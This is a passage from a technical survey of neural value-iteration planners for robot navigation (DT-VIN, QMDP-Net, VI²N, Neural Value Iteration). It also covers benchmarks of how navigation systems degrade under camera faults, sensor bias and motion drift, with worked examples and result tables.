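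DT-VIN also adds a training term called the adaptive highway loss. If the goal is 40 steps away, 40 sweeps should be enough to choose the right move. In a 600-layer network, the loss therefore measures the error at layers 40, 50, 60 and so on up to 600, which gives the earlier layers a more direct training signal. Computing it requires the length of the shortest path for every training example. Measuring the error at every layer, regardless of the route's length, gave worse results than leaving out the extra term.

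The following results come from the June 2024 version of the paper. Each is the percentage of runs that reached the goal at the best depth tested for that network.

| Maze and length of shortest route | VIN | GPPN | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 cells a side, 1–100 steps | 68.41 | 95.71 | 90.67 | 100.00 |
| 35 cells a side, 100–200 steps | 0.00 | 0.39 | 65.50 | 99.99 |
| 35 cells a side, 200–300 steps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 54.40 | 99.77 |
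| 100 cells a side, 1–600 steps | 45.05 | 75.72 | 69.12 | 99.98 |
| 100 cells a side, 600–1,200 steps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 99.56 |
| 100 cells a side, 1,200–1,800 steps | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 88.65 |

For comparison, Wang, Wu and colleagues put the original VIN's limit at 120 steps in a 25-by-25 maze. In the paper's lay summary, DT-VIN plans "across 5,000 steps", but 5,000 is the number of layers, and the longest routes in DT-VIN's test mazes had 1,800 steps. GPPN may have scored zero on the largest mazes partly because GPU limits kept it to 600 layers there.

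DT-VIN also did best in ViZDoom, a simulator with first-person views. Before planning began, a separate network reconstructed the whole maze from four pictures taken at every position. CALVIN's partly visible mazes were harder in this respect, because the robot had to explore them.

### What 5,000 layers cost

Wang, Wu and colleagues say DT-VIN's main limitation is how much computation it needs. Its transition layer is tiny, with 324 weights compared with 36 in the equivalent VIN, but repeating the update takes a lot of computation. With 10,000 cells, four actions and nine weights per action, each sweep takes 360,000 multiplications, and 5,000 sweeps take 1.8 billion. A GPU can do that many quickly, but it has to finish each sweep before it starts the next.

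Dijkstra's algorithm always finds the shortest route if one exists, and on the same map it would need about 40,000 checks of neighbouring cells. Wang, Wu and colleagues used it to calculate the route lengths for their tests. Like the original VIN, DT-VIN offers no advantage to an engineer who already has a correct map.

Training needs more memory than planning does, because ordinary backpropagation stores the results of every layer. The value maps alone contain 50 million numbers for one maze of this size. *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* avoids this storage by computing the training signal from the equation that the final values satisfy, so the backward pass doesn't need more memory or computation as the number of sweeps grows.

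### Whether DT-VIN's transitions are readable

The softmax makes DT-VIN's transitions look like probabilities, and Wang, Wu and colleagues say it gives them a statistical meaning. Unlike CALVIN's training, DT-VIN's does not compare the transitions with the robot's movements. DT-VIN could therefore learn transitions that describe a slipping robot, as long as they led to the right moves. In these mazes every permitted move succeeds, so an accurate model would give each action one certain outcome, and an engineer could check the learned transitions for departures from that.

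The maze version of DT-VIN is easier to check than you might expect of a network with 5,000 layers. Every layer uses the same transitions, and a cell's transitions depend only on the three-by-three patch of walls and floor around it. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible patches with 36 numbers each, so a list of 18,432 numbers would cover the transitions of every possible maze. A program could check every entry, as it could with the ACAS Xu table. The list would not explain the whole planner, since a final layer turns the values into moves.

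The list is short only because each cell is either wall or floor. If the input were a greyscale photograph of terrain, a three-by-three patch could take 256⁹ forms, or about 5 × 10²¹. Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest a more sophisticated transition network for real robots, which would make the transitions even harder to check. CALVIN should remain easier to check after that change, because an engineer could still examine the robot's motion separately from the estimate of where it can go.

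### What "real-world" means in the lunar task

The ICML 2025 version of the DT-VIN paper adds a test that its abstract calls "the real-world Lunar rover navigation task". The lay summary describes it as planning routes for lunar rovers, but neither text mentions a rover that followed those routes. "Real-world" could refer only to a map of real lunar terrain, so the term alone is not evidence that DT-VIN can control a robot on rough ground.

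### Leaving safety to another component

*Rover-IRL* (Pflueger, Agha and Sukhatme, 2019) also describes a value iteration planner for rovers. It learns to plan routes on Mars from example paths, but leaves safety guarantees to a hand-designed local planner that handles the terrain immediately ahead. The main change to the VIN is meant to improve training: the network averages the action values in each cell, weighted by the probability of each action, instead of keeping only the highest. For action values of 7 and 6, a standard softmax gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the cell gets 6.73 instead of 7, and the training signal reaches both actions.

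This division of work suits a slow rover that can stop safely. If the network's route crosses a boulder, the local planner can reject it, and the rover loses time. But this protects the rover only from hazards the local planner can detect and identify, and it may not identify soft sand until the wheels sink.

Cui's 2023 thesis adds Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis to a VIN. A controller that keeps the robot within the safe positions computed by the analysis prevents collisions even if the VIN plans badly, provided that the robot moves as the model assumes and the obstacle map is correct. The guarantee would be the same with any other planner. It doesn't help a VIN that has to infer obstacles from images, because the analysis would then depend on the same uncertain perception.

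### Value iteration planners on physical robots

Some VINs have come closer to deployment on real robots than CALVIN did. Ishida and Henriques cite two papers on this, by Schleich, Klamt and Behnke (2019) and by Nie and colleagues (2021). In both papers, the network receives an occupancy map and a goal map, so another system has to handle perception.

The network in *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation* also builds its own map from camera images, and it plans on that map with a VIN at several scales. Gupta and colleagues trained it entirely in simulation. In a later version of the paper, they report running it on physical robots indoors and judge its performance reasonable.

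Such trials show that a value iteration planner can control a robot, but not how often it fails. Ishida and Henriques write that their models' reliability is "far from guaranteed" and that anyone deploying them must consider additional hardware safety systems.

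## Planning with an uncertain position or goal: QMDP-Net and VI²N

VIN, CALVIN and DT-VIN all choose a move by looking up scores at the robot's current cell, so they only work if that cell is known. It may not be known if, for example, a delivery robot has just restarted in a hospital with four identical wards. Even when the robot's position is known, it may be unclear which of two rooms ordered the parcel. QMDP-Net (2017) and VI²N (2026) plan with a belief instead of a known state. QMDP-Net can steer a robot under uncertainty, but its planning rule assigns no value to actions whose only benefit is reducing that uncertainty. VI²N was designed to value such information-gathering actions.

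### Averaging scores over the belief

*QMDP-Net* (Karkus, Hsu and Lee, 2017) combines a belief filter and a planner in one network and trains them together. The filter does the usual POMDP belief update, using motion and observation probabilities learned in training.

The planner runs a fixed number of value iteration sweeps, as a VIN does, to give every action a score Q(s,a) in every cell. It then averages the scores over the belief:

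$$q(a) = \sum_s b(s)\, Q(s,a)$$

This rule is QMDP, a hand-written algorithm that Karkus and colleagues take from *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). It takes little computation because it only needs the solution of the ordinary MDP, in which the robot knows its state.

The rule works well in the four-cell corridor with its goal in cell 3. After one failed attempt to move east, the robot's belief over the four cells was 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If the goal is worth 10, a move costs 1, and the planner scores moves as if they always succeed, east scores 8 in cell 1, 9 in cell 2 and 8 in cell 4. Weighted by the belief, east averages 8.45 and west 7.9, so the robot tries east again. After the second failure, the belief in cell 4 is 0.736 and the averages are 8.16 for east and 8.47 for west, so the robot turns round. It learned where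 it was without planning to, because the moves it made to reach the goal happened to reveal its position.

### A junction where the robot should go and look

QMDP fails when the useful information is off the route. Suppose a robot at a junction is carrying a parcel that belongs in either the left or right room, with equal probability. Entering the correct room gives a reward of 20, entering the wrong one gives −20, and entering either ends the run. One cell ahead is an alcove with a notice board that names the correct room, and one cell behind is an empty alcove. Each move subtracts 2 from the total reward, and each turn spent waiting subtracts 3 because the robot blocks the corridor.

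If the robot knew the room, the junction would be worth 20 − 2 = 18 and either alcove 16. QMDP scores each action for both possible rooms and averages:

- Waiting scores −3 + 18 = 15.
- Going to the notice board scores −2 + 16 = 14.
- Going to the empty alcove also scores 14.
- Entering the left room scores 18 if it is correct and −22 if it is wrong, which averages −2. The right room scores the same.

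So the robot waits. Nothing has changed by the next turn, so it keeps waiting, losing 3 points each turn. The score of 15 was correct only if the robot would know the room one turn later. *Partial Observability*, a set of lecture slides by Sutton and Barto, describes this as the method's assumption that all uncertainty disappears in one step. Under this assumption, the robot will know the room next turn whatever it does, so the trip to the notice board is a detour worth no more than a trip to the empty alcove.

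Karkus and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 29-by-29 maze. The robot should have turned left from some of its possible positions and right from others, but staying put scored best on average across them, so it got stuck and gathered no information. They then gave the planner deliberately false penalties, making the penalty for staying 50 times as large and the penalty for turning right ten times as large. QMDP's success rate rose from 63.2 to 93 per cent, although the average run took 71 steps instead of 54.

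### How QMDP-Net outperformed its teacher

A trained network can learn helpful errors like these without an engineer choosing them. Karkus and colleagues trained QMDP-Net to imitate QMDP, which had the correct model of each environment. They kept only the runs in which QMDP reached the goal. The network received the map, the goal, the starting belief and the sequence of actions and readings, but not the robot's true positions.

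The robot could sense only whether each of the four neighbouring cells was blocked. In the noisy versions, a move failed with probability 0.2 and each of the four readings was wrong with probability 0.1, so all four were right only 66 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of simulated runs that reached the goal, and includes a convolutional network with an LSTM memory for comparison.

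| Task | QMDP, correct model | QMDP-Net | Convolutional network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| New grids, 18 cells a side, noisy | 98.1 | 98.8 | 41.4 |
| New mazes, 29 cells a side, no noise | 63.2 | 98.0 | 9.2 |
| New mazes, 19 cells a side, noisy | 63.1 | 93.9 | 19.2 |
| Hallway2, a benchmark built to expose QMDP's weakness | 37.3 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| One fixed grid, new starts and goals | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.4 |

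The last row suggests that the built-in planner helps QMDP-Net handle new maps. The convolutional network did as well as QMDP-Net on a single map, where it could learn good routes directly, but it mostly failed on new maps. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2017) suspected that QMDP-Net had an unfair advantage, because the expert used the same algorithm that was built into the network. That may explain part of QMDP-Net's lead over the other networks, but not how it beat the expert. Training only on the expert's successful runs is probably a bigger reason for that result, because when Karkus and colleagues also trained the network on QMDP's failures, it did no better than QMDP.

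The learned errors make the planner harder to read. Karkus and colleagues call the learned models "incorrect" but useful. The planner's transition probabilities differ from the filter's, although both describe the same robot, and an action inside the planner need not correspond to the robot action with the same number. The values in the reward map aren't the task's rewards, although they are sensibly low on obstacles and high at the goal. The belief, however, stayed reasonably close to the correct one in the run they plotted, so an engineer could display it to see where the filter places the robot.

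Extra sweeps don't always help when the model is wrong. Karkus and colleagues trained QMDP-Net on small grids with 90 sweeps, then ran it in simulation on laser maps of real buildings. On a map of an Intel laboratory, the success rate rose from 40.8 per cent with 90 sweeps to 83.4 with 180 and 94.4 with 450. On a map of an MIT building, it rose from 86.2 per cent with 90 sweeps to 96 with 180, then fell to 91.4 with 450. They attribute such losses to training, which had fitted the model to a particular number of sweeps.

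Helpful errors have limits. At the junction, a higher penalty for waiting would get the robot moving, but the notice board and the empty alcove would still tie at 14. Penalizing waiting works in a maze, where almost any movement reveals something, but it doesn't help much when only one cell provides the information the robot needs.

### Planning for pairs of states

VI²N (Value Iteration with Value of Information Network) keeps QMDP-Net's belief filter but replaces its averaging step. *Information-Based Value Iteration Networks for Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) bases it on a hand-written method from *A Fast Pairwise Heuristic for Planning under Uncertainty* (Khalvati and Mackworth, 2013). Planning for every possible belief takes too much computation, so the method plans for the smallest uncertain situations, where the robot is equally likely to be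 in either of two states. A grid with 400 free cells has 79,800 such pairs of states.

The network begins with ordinary value iteration, which gives each single state a value V(s). It then checks whether one sensor reading would tell the two states of a pair apart. States s and s′ count as distinguishable if

$$\sum_o \Big[ p(o \mid s)\big(1 - p(o \mid s')\big) + p(o \mid s')\big(1 - p(o \mid s)\big) \Big] \ge 2\lambda$$

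where the sum runs over all possible readings o. With perfect sensors the left side is 2 if the two states give different readings and 0 if they give the same one, and λ is 1. With noisy sensors a designer sets λ slightly below 1.

A distinguishable pair gets the average of its two ordinary values, because the robot will know its state as soon as it reads its sensors. Every other pair starts at the lowest possible reward, and the network improves its value by running value iteration on the pairs:

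$$V(s,s') = \max_a \Big[ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R(s) + R(s')\big) + \gamma \sum_{u,u'} P(u \mid s,a)\, P(u' \mid s',a)\, V(u,u') \Big]$$

The same action applies to both states, since the robot can't yet tell which one it is in. A pair can therefore reach a high value only if some sequence of actions leads to a place where the readings will differ. To choose a move, the network weights the pair scores by the belief in both states:

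$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s,s'} b(s)\, b(s')\, Q(s,s',a)$$

At the junction, the two states share a position but have different correct rooms. The robot can tell them apart only at the notice board, where the pair is worth 16. Going there from the junction scores −2 + 16 = 14, so the junction pair is worth 14. Waiting scores −3 + 14 = 11, because the robot would still not know the room. Going to the empty alcove scores 10, because the robot would have to come back.

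When the two rooms are equally likely, the action rule gives half its weight to the pairing of one room with the other. The remaining half is split between the pairings of each room with itself. These involve no uncertainty, so they keep their ordinary scores.

| Action at the junction | QMDP | Pair of different rooms | VI²N's action rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| Go to the notice board | 14 | 14 | 14 |
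| Go to the empty alcove | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Enter either room | −2 | −2 | −2 |

VI²N sends the robot to the notice board, and the notice board no longer ties with the empty alcove.

The test for telling states apart is cruder than the belief update because it uses only one reading at a time. In the tiger problem, a standard POMDP exercise in Sutton and Barto's slides, an agent listens to find out which of two doors hides a tiger, and hears the correct side 85 per cent of the time. The left side of the test is 1.49 here. If a designer set λ to 0.8, the threshold would be 1.6 and the two states would count as indistinguishable, even though an agent that started with equal odds and heard the same side twice would be 97 per cent sure of the tiger's location. The value map can therefore depend heavily on λ, which the designer sets by hand.

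### Where VI²N wins

Chen and colleagues compared VI²N with QMDP-Net on two navigation tasks. In the first, the robot knew the goal but not its own position on a map of 20 by 20 cells, and could sense only its own cell and the four around it. In the second, it knew its position on a map of 10 by 10 cells but not which of two to four possible goals was real. The real goal carried a large reward and the others a large penalty. Only a landmark cell revealed which goal was real. The table shows success rates on new maps of the same type.

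| Task | VI²N (%) | QMDP-Net (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown position, random obstacles (10% of cells) | 95 | 96 |
| Unknown position, clustered obstacles (10%) | 91 | 89 |
| Unknown position, long walls (first of three settings) | 77 | 69 |
| Unknown position, four copies of one room (5%) | 76 | 61 |
| Unknown position, four copies of one room (15%) | 65 | 41 |
| Unknown goal, two possible goals | 98 | 57 |
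| Unknown goal, four possible goals | 95 | 51 |
| Unknown goal, two possible goals, random movement | 91 | 27 |
| Unknown goal, four possible goals, 20 by 20 map | 79 | 27 |

VI²N has no advantage over QMDP-Net among random obstacles. The surroundings there vary enough that a robot can work out its position within a few steps in any direction, so QMDP's assumption is nearly true. VI²N does better in maps made of four copies of the same room, where the robot has to travel to find a difference between them, but it still failed in about a third of the runs on the hardest of these maps.

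The networks differed most on the landmark task, where VI²N visited the landmark in 96 per cent of runs on average and QMDP-Net in 34 per cent. QMDP-Net's success rate of 57 per cent was not much better than the 50 per cent a robot could get by picking one of the two possible goals at random and driving there. In the version with random movement, the robot went in the intended direction with probability 0.6, slipped to each side with probability 0.1, and otherwise stayed where it was.

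Chen and colleagues also varied how many sweeps each stage of VI²N ran in the four-goal task. It succeeded in 95 per cent of runs with 40 sweeps over single states and 20 over pairs. The success rate was 41 per cent with 20 sweeps over single states and one over pairs, and 45 per cent with one over single states and 60 over pairs. The robot needs the pair values to find the landmark and the single-state values to find the goal afterwards.

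Storing a value for every pair of states takes a large table, which Chen and colleagues shrink by splitting the state into a part the robot can see and a part it can't. In the landmark task the position is known, so only possible goals need pairing. With four goals on a 10 by 10 map, that cuts the table from 160,000 entries to 1,600. The table can't be reduced this way when the position is hidden.

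### A map of informative places

An ordinary value map doesn't show why the robot would visit the notice board. When the robot is at the junction, the map shows 18 for its own cell and 16 for both alcoves, so a person watching it enter an alcove would reasonably suspect a fault. The pair values are 14 at the junction, 16 at the notice board and 12 at the empty alcove, so the notice board stands out on a map of them, although it carries no reward.

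VI²N produces such a picture for any map by adding up, for each state, the values of all the pairs that include it. In Chen and colleagues' examples, this second value map highlights the landmark, while the ordinary value map highlights the goal. They say the second map explains why the robot took certain actions and visited certain areas. QMDP-Net's value map did not show informative places, even in environments where QMDP-Net performed well.

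The second map is also more directly connected to the calculation than many of the pictures from earlier networks. Chen and colleagues did not train the pair stage separately. It reuses the motion probabilities and rewards learned for single states, so it has no extra learned weights that could change what the pair values mean. The single-state model is still learned, however, and could contain useful errors like those in QMDP-Net's model.

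An observer would also need to see the robot's belief. The sum treats all pairs alike, so the map shows where information is available on that floor plan, whether or not the robot still needs it. The notice board stays just as bright after the robot has read it. With the two maps and a display of the belief, a supervisor could see that the robot is unsure which room it is in, that the information it needs is in the alcove, and that it will go to the goal afterwards. Chen and colleagues present example maps but did not test whether people could use them to predict or check a robot's moves.

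### What both networks were given

The comparison tests little besides planning, because Chen and colleagues gave both networks the correct observation model and a perfect belief update. Neither had to learn a filter, as the original QMDP-Net did. This makes the comparison of planners fair, but it doesn't show how the networks perform when the observation model is wrong. The main tests of unknown position also had no sensor or movement noise. Chen and colleagues say that both networks maintained their performance with noise added, but they don't give success rates for those tests.

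In one test, Chen and colleagues altered the maps of four identical rooms, with obstacles in 10 per cent of cells, by turning five empty cells in one room into obstacles. VI²N's success rate fell from 74 to 68 per cent and QMDP-Net's from 51 to 48. In principle the change made the task easier, because the altered room now looked different from the other three, but both networks had trained only on symmetric maps. Given the reported spread of 3 to 5 points, the falls don't show that either network is fragile, though the new clues evidently didn't improve VI²N's results.

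Both networks learned by imitating an expert on small square grids. Both assume that movement and sensing follow the same rules in every cell, which is false if the robot slips on one wet patch of floor. Neither paper reports a test on a physical robot.

Neither network comes with a limit on how much reward its approximation can lose, but a hand-written planner from the same year does. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) bases its planner on the value of information, which is the difference between the best result a robot can expect if it uses its observations and the best if it ignores them. At the junction, this difference is 14 − (−2) = 16. The planner skips the observations wherever the difference is at most a chosen fraction κ of the value, which makes the search much smaller. With four actions and ten possible readings, planning five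 steps ahead involves about 100 million histories, compared with 1,024 if the planner ignores the readings.

They prove that over a long horizon this shortcut loses at most κR/(1−γ)², where R is the largest possible reward. The bound is loose. With κ = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and R = 20, it allows a loss of 20, the whole reward for the correct room. It also assumes a correct model, but an assessor can use it to see how the worst case depends on the designer's choice of κ.

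### Neural Value Iteration and larger problems

POMDP solvers traditionally store their answer as value vectors, one for each plan, with one number for each state. At the junction, the plan "read the notice board, then enter the correct room" has the vector (14, 14), because it earns 14 whichever room is correct. "Enter the left room" has the vector (18, −22). The robot weights the numbers in each vector by its belief in each state and follows the plan with the highest total. An engineer can read the policy from these numbers. Entering the left room at once is better only if the robot is more than 90 per cent sure that the left room is correct.

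These lists become unmanageable in large problems. RockSample(20,20) is a simulated task in which a robot on a 20 by 20 grid decides which of 20 rocks are worth collecting, using a sensor that is less accurate at a distance. The 400 positions and 2²⁰ combinations of good and bad rocks make 419 million states. You, Çakır and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Value Iteration*, replace each vector with a small neural network that takes a state and returns its value. They put the storage for one explicit vector at more than 14 GB, against less than 20 MB for a network. (At eight bytes a number, the values alone would take about 3.4 GB, but that is still a lot for one vector among many.)

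The table shows the average discounted reward. The SARSOP solver stores explicit vectors, and MCVI estimates the values by repeated simulation instead of storing them.

| Problem | States | SARSOP | MCVI | Neural Value Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample(7,8) | 12,544 | 21.57 | 17.34 | 18.95 |
| RockSample(11,11) | 247,808 | 19.09 | 13.78 | 17.51 |
| RockSample(20,20) | 419,430,400 | Could not run | 4.57 | 12.31 |

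The explicit vectors gave better average results than Neural Value Iteration when they fit in memory. On the largest problem, Neural Value Iteration did far better than the other methods that You and colleagues tested. In the preprint, they call its solutions near-optimal. In the abstract of the published version, You, Çakır and colleagues (2026) claim only that the method scales to problems that existing offline solvers cannot handle, and add that it needs just a simulator it can sample from.

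An engineer can still query one of these networks for the value of any single state, but can't check all 419 million, and the values between the sampled states are the network's estimates. The finished policy is easier to inspect than these values. You et al. can remove the networks before the robot runs, leaving a graph where each node specifies an action and each possible reading leads to another node. An assessor could trace what the robot will do after any sequence of readings. The graph doesn't show why an action is a good one, and it applies to only one problem, so a new floor plan requires planning again. You et al. allowed 24 hours for each of the largest problems, whereas QMDP-Net and VI²N can plan on a new map without retraining.

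## Tests under sensor corruption and drift

QMDP-Net and VI²N let a robot plan when it is unsure of its position, but their belief updates assume that each sensor error is independent of the last. Many real faults persist. A gyroscope that overstates how fast the robot is turning will probably still do so a minute later, and by then the estimated position will be further off.

Tests of navigation systems involve four kinds of fault:

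- Corrupted images or depth readings, for example from a dirty lens or from glass that a depth camera can't detect. The planner gets a wrong picture of the surroundings.
- Random noise, which makes each reading wrong by a different amount. Averaging several readings reduces it.
- Persistent bias, which shifts every reading the same way and causes drift when the robot adds the readings up.
- Movement that the robot did not command, caused by a slope, a gust of wind or a worn wheel. The sensors may be working perfectly, in which case the planner can use their readings to correct the movement.

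A planner can cope well with one sensor fault and fail completely under another, so calling it robust to sensor error means little without specifying which fault.

### How a small bias becomes a large position error

A wheeled robot can estimate its heading by adding up the turning rates from its gyroscope, then use that heading and its wheel speed to estimate its position. Suppose the gyroscope has a bias b of 0.1 degrees per second (0.00175 radians per second) and the robot drives at a speed v of 0.5 m/s, trying to keep a straight line. After t seconds its heading is wrong by bt, and its sideways error is approximately

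$$y(t) \approx \int_0^t v\,b\,\tau \, d\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\, v\, b\, t^2$$

| Time (s) | Distance driven (m) | Heading error (degrees) | Sideways error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 15 | 3 | 0.39 |
| 60 | 30 | 6 | 1.57 |

Doubling the time quadruples the error. Random noise of the same size causes much less error because it partly cancels out. If the gyroscope's error were an independent random value every second, with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees per second, the typical sideways error after a minute would be about 0.23 m.

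Suppose an engineer has proved that the robot avoids every mapped obstacle as long as its position error stays below 0.1 m. VIA's proofs likewise assume a bound on the input errors. With the biased gyroscope, the engineer's proof stops applying after about 15 seconds unless something corrects the position. If a correction at that point fixes the position but not the heading, which is already off by 1.5 degrees, the error passes 0.1 m again about six seconds later.

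Drift affects only the parts of a system that depend on an accumulated position. A local planner that avoids obstacles using the latest laser scan still gets their positions relative to the robot from that scan. But a planner that looks up the robot's position on a stored map, as a VIN does, will plan from the wrong location.

### How repeated readings can make a robot confidently wrong

A belief filter is meant to catch position errors by comparing the robot's sensor readings with the map, but it can make those errors worse if the readings are biased.

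Suppose a robot is standing in a corridor 4 m from the end wall. It could be in either of two cells, one centred 4 m from the wall and the other 4.5 m, and it starts with equal odds. Its laser overstates every distance by 0.3 m, but its belief update assumes unbiased, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Each reading r multiplies the odds of the wrong cell (the one at 4.5 m) by

$$\exp\!\left( \frac{(r-4)^2 - (r-4.5)^2}{2 \times 0.2^2} \right)$$

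The readings average 4.3 m, which gives exp(0.625), or about 1.87. The robot's belief in the wrong cell is about 65 per cent after one typical reading, 96 per cent after five and 99.8 per cent after ten. A laser that scans ten times a second would reach 99.8 per cent in one second, without the robot moving.

The value map can be correct throughout. If there is a doorway on the left of the cell at 4.5 m, the best move from that cell may be to turn left. But the robot is actually half a metre further along the corridor, so it turns left into the wall. Planning over a belief doesn't help, because QMDP-Net and VI²N weight their scores by the belief, and nearly all of the belief is on the wrong cell. The belief would also show too little uncertainty to prompt VI²N to look for a landmark.

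One remedy is to model the bias. If the filter allows for an unknown offset shared by all the readings, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the same readings never raise the belief in the wrong cell above 57 per cent. The belief stays uncertain, so a planner like VI²N can send the robot to look for better evidence. But the designer has to anticipate the bias and choose a sensible standard deviation for it.

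### Early tests: wrong positions and wrong movements

Rosano, Furnari and colleagues (2020), in *On Embodied Visual Navigation in Real Environments Through Habitat*, compared errors in a robot's position reading with errors in its movement. They tested an end-to-end network, with no map or separate planner, in a simulated copy of a 150-square-metre office. At each step the network received a camera image and the goal's position relative to the robot. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 0.2 m of the goal.

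The tests used only random Gaussian noise. The medium noise level for movement, with standard deviations of 0.1 m and 10 degrees, came from measurements on a real Sanbot Elf robot. The medium level for position, 0.4 m and 15 degrees, represented the typical error of an indoor system that estimates position from images. The table gives success rates over 1,000 runs, before and after training with the same noise.

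| Noise level | Position noise (%) | Position noise, trained with it (%) | Movement noise (%) | Movement noise, trained with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | – | 99.1 | – |
| Small | 89.1 | 93.8 | 98.9 | 98.2 |
| Medium | 56.6 | 79.1 | 97.0 | 97.4 |
| Large | 18.7 | 41.3 | 88.6 | 93.4 |

The network handled movement noise well because it could use the next position reading to correct its course. It had no way to correct for errors in the position reading itself. Part of the drop in success comes from the strict 0.2 m target, since at medium position noise the robot finished an average of 0.24 m from the goal, just outside the target. A persistent bias would lower the success rate further. With a constant position error of 0.4 m, an otherwise perfect network would stop 0.4 m from the goal every time and never succeed.

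Training with noise did not help in every setting. When Rosano and colleagues replaced the simulated images with photographs of the office and added small amounts of both kinds of noise, the network trained without noise succeeded in 78.8 per cent of runs, while the network trained with noise succeeded in 62.7 per cent.

*ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) added persistent movement faults and a wider range of image faults. Its main agents were also networks without maps, tested in simulated apartments. When the task was to reach a given coordinate, each agent had a simulated GPS and compass that always gave the true direction and distance to the goal. The table shows success rates for an agent with a colour camera and for another that also had a depth camera, which the image faults did not affect.

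| Fault | Colour only (%) | Colour and depth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Low light | 94.4 | 99.5 |
| Narrower field of view | 42.5 | 89.1 |
| Dirt or water on the lens | 33.6 | 98.9 |
| Forward steps drift to one side | 95.7 | 93.4 |
| Robot can't turn left, or can't turn right | 20.6 | 20.6 |

In the fifth fault, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues call "motion drift", each 0.25 m step could carry the robot up to 0.043 m sideways. The colour-only agent lost about three points. But the GPS and compass stayed correct, so the agent could detect the error and steer back. A robot that relied on its own odometry would not have had that information, so this result doesn't show that the agent can tolerate drift in its estimated position.

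In a second task, the agents had to find a named object without a position sensor. Drifting movement lowered the colour-only agent's success rate from 31.1 to 29.7 per cent, and dirt on the lens lowered it to 6.8 per cent. These agents kept no coordinates that drift could corrupt, but they failed more than two-thirds of the time even without a fault.

They also tested Occupancy Anticipation, a system with an explicit map that had won the 2020 Habitat Challenge for coordinate navigation. With only a colour camera, its success rate fell from 88.9 to 47.5 per cent when the lens was dirty. This 41-point loss was smaller than the 65-point loss for the agent without a map, although the two ran in different buildings. When the map-based system also had a clean depth camera, dirt on the colour camera's lens did not lower its success rate. Under the challenge's noisy conditions, however, dirt reduced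 the success rate of the version with depth from 65.9 to 41.6 per cent.

The remedies tested on the agent without a map were unreliable. Training on randomly cropped, shifted and recoloured images raised its success rate with a narrow field of view from 42.5 to 71.7 per cent, but lowered its success rate with a dirty lens from 33.6 to 23.9 per cent.

### When the depth camera fails

Clean depth readings protected both kinds of system from bad colour images, so the next test is to corrupt those readings. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) corrupted the depth readings of four recent systems and the colour images of seven. Three of the seven follow written instructions and four search for a named object.

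NaVid, Uni-NaVid and PSL use only colour images. The other four also use depth to build some kind of map. VLFM, for example, maps the space it has seen and uses a vision-language model to choose which edge of the explored area to visit next. It is modular because mapping and choosing a destination are separate steps.

Success rates generally fell more for the systems without depth when colour images were corrupted. When the camera randomly lost whole frames, the success rates of NaVid, Uni-NaVid and PSL fell by 22 to 27 percentage points, compared with 15 for ETPNav and none for L3MVN, which both use depth. Averaged over all eight image faults, VLFM kept 94 per cent of its normal success rate, while Uni-NaVid kept 64 per cent and NaVid 62 per cent.

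Depth faults changed the ranking. The table gives success rates for the four systems that use depth. "Echoes" are false distances caused by light bouncing off corners or glossy surfaces before it returns to the sensor.

| System | No fault (%) | Random depth noise (%) | Echoes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETPNav | 56 | 53 | 53 |
| WMNav | 55 | 49 | 47 |
| L3MVN | 50 | 2 | 34 |
| VLFM | 50 | 0 | 27 |

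VLFM, which coped best with bad images, never reached its goal under random depth noise because, as Jiang and colleagues explain, false distances distort the occupancy map. A few phantom obstacles in a doorway are enough to make any planner treat the doorway as closed. An engineer looking at the map could probably spot the fault at once, but the robot would still be stuck.

ETPNav and WMNav both use maps but lost only a few points, so having a map did not in itself decide the outcome. WMNav makes its decisions from colour images and uses depth only to place things in space, which limits the damage from corrupted depth readings. ETPNav predicts its waypoints from depth alone and still resisted the noise in this test, but on a second set of instructions, just rounding the depth values lowered its success rate from 65 to 48 per cent.

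Maps did not protect against badly worded instructions. Rewriting the instructions in a formal or professional style lowered ETPNav's success by 37 to 40 points and NaVid's by 22 to 26. Jiang and colleagues suggest that ETPNav's smaller language component was trained on too narrow a range of phrasing. Using a language model to restate the instructions in a standard form recovered part of the loss for all three instruction-following systems.

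Several remedies for camera faults were tested on ETPNav. With small correction layers added to its depth network, it kept 89 per cent of its normal success rate under depth faults, up from 62 per cent, but the same approach failed on its colour network. Training on corrupted data worked better when one fault lasted for a whole run than when the fault changed with every image. ETPNav kept 72 per cent of its normal success rate under depth faults with the first method and 67 per cent with the second.

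ETPNav and Uni-NaVid also ran on a physical robot in a laboratory. Both reached the goal in 25 steps under normal conditions. In noisy low light, Uni-NaVid failed and ETPNav took 50 steps, or 42 after training on corrupted data. With lost frames, Uni-NaVid failed again and ETPNav took 52 steps, or 46 after that training. These results agree with the simulated ones for colour images, but step counts don't show how often either system would fail. The robot trial did not include depth faults, which did the most damage in simulation.

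NavTrust covers images from a shaking camera but leaves wheel slip and other movement errors to later work. It doesn't test odometry drift.

### Pushing the robot off course

*Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) disturbed the robot's motion but left its images accurate. It tested three end-to-end models in simulation, none with an explicit planner, on following a person described in words. After each commanded step, the simulator shifted or turned the robot a little further, and the next image showed the view from its actual position and heading.

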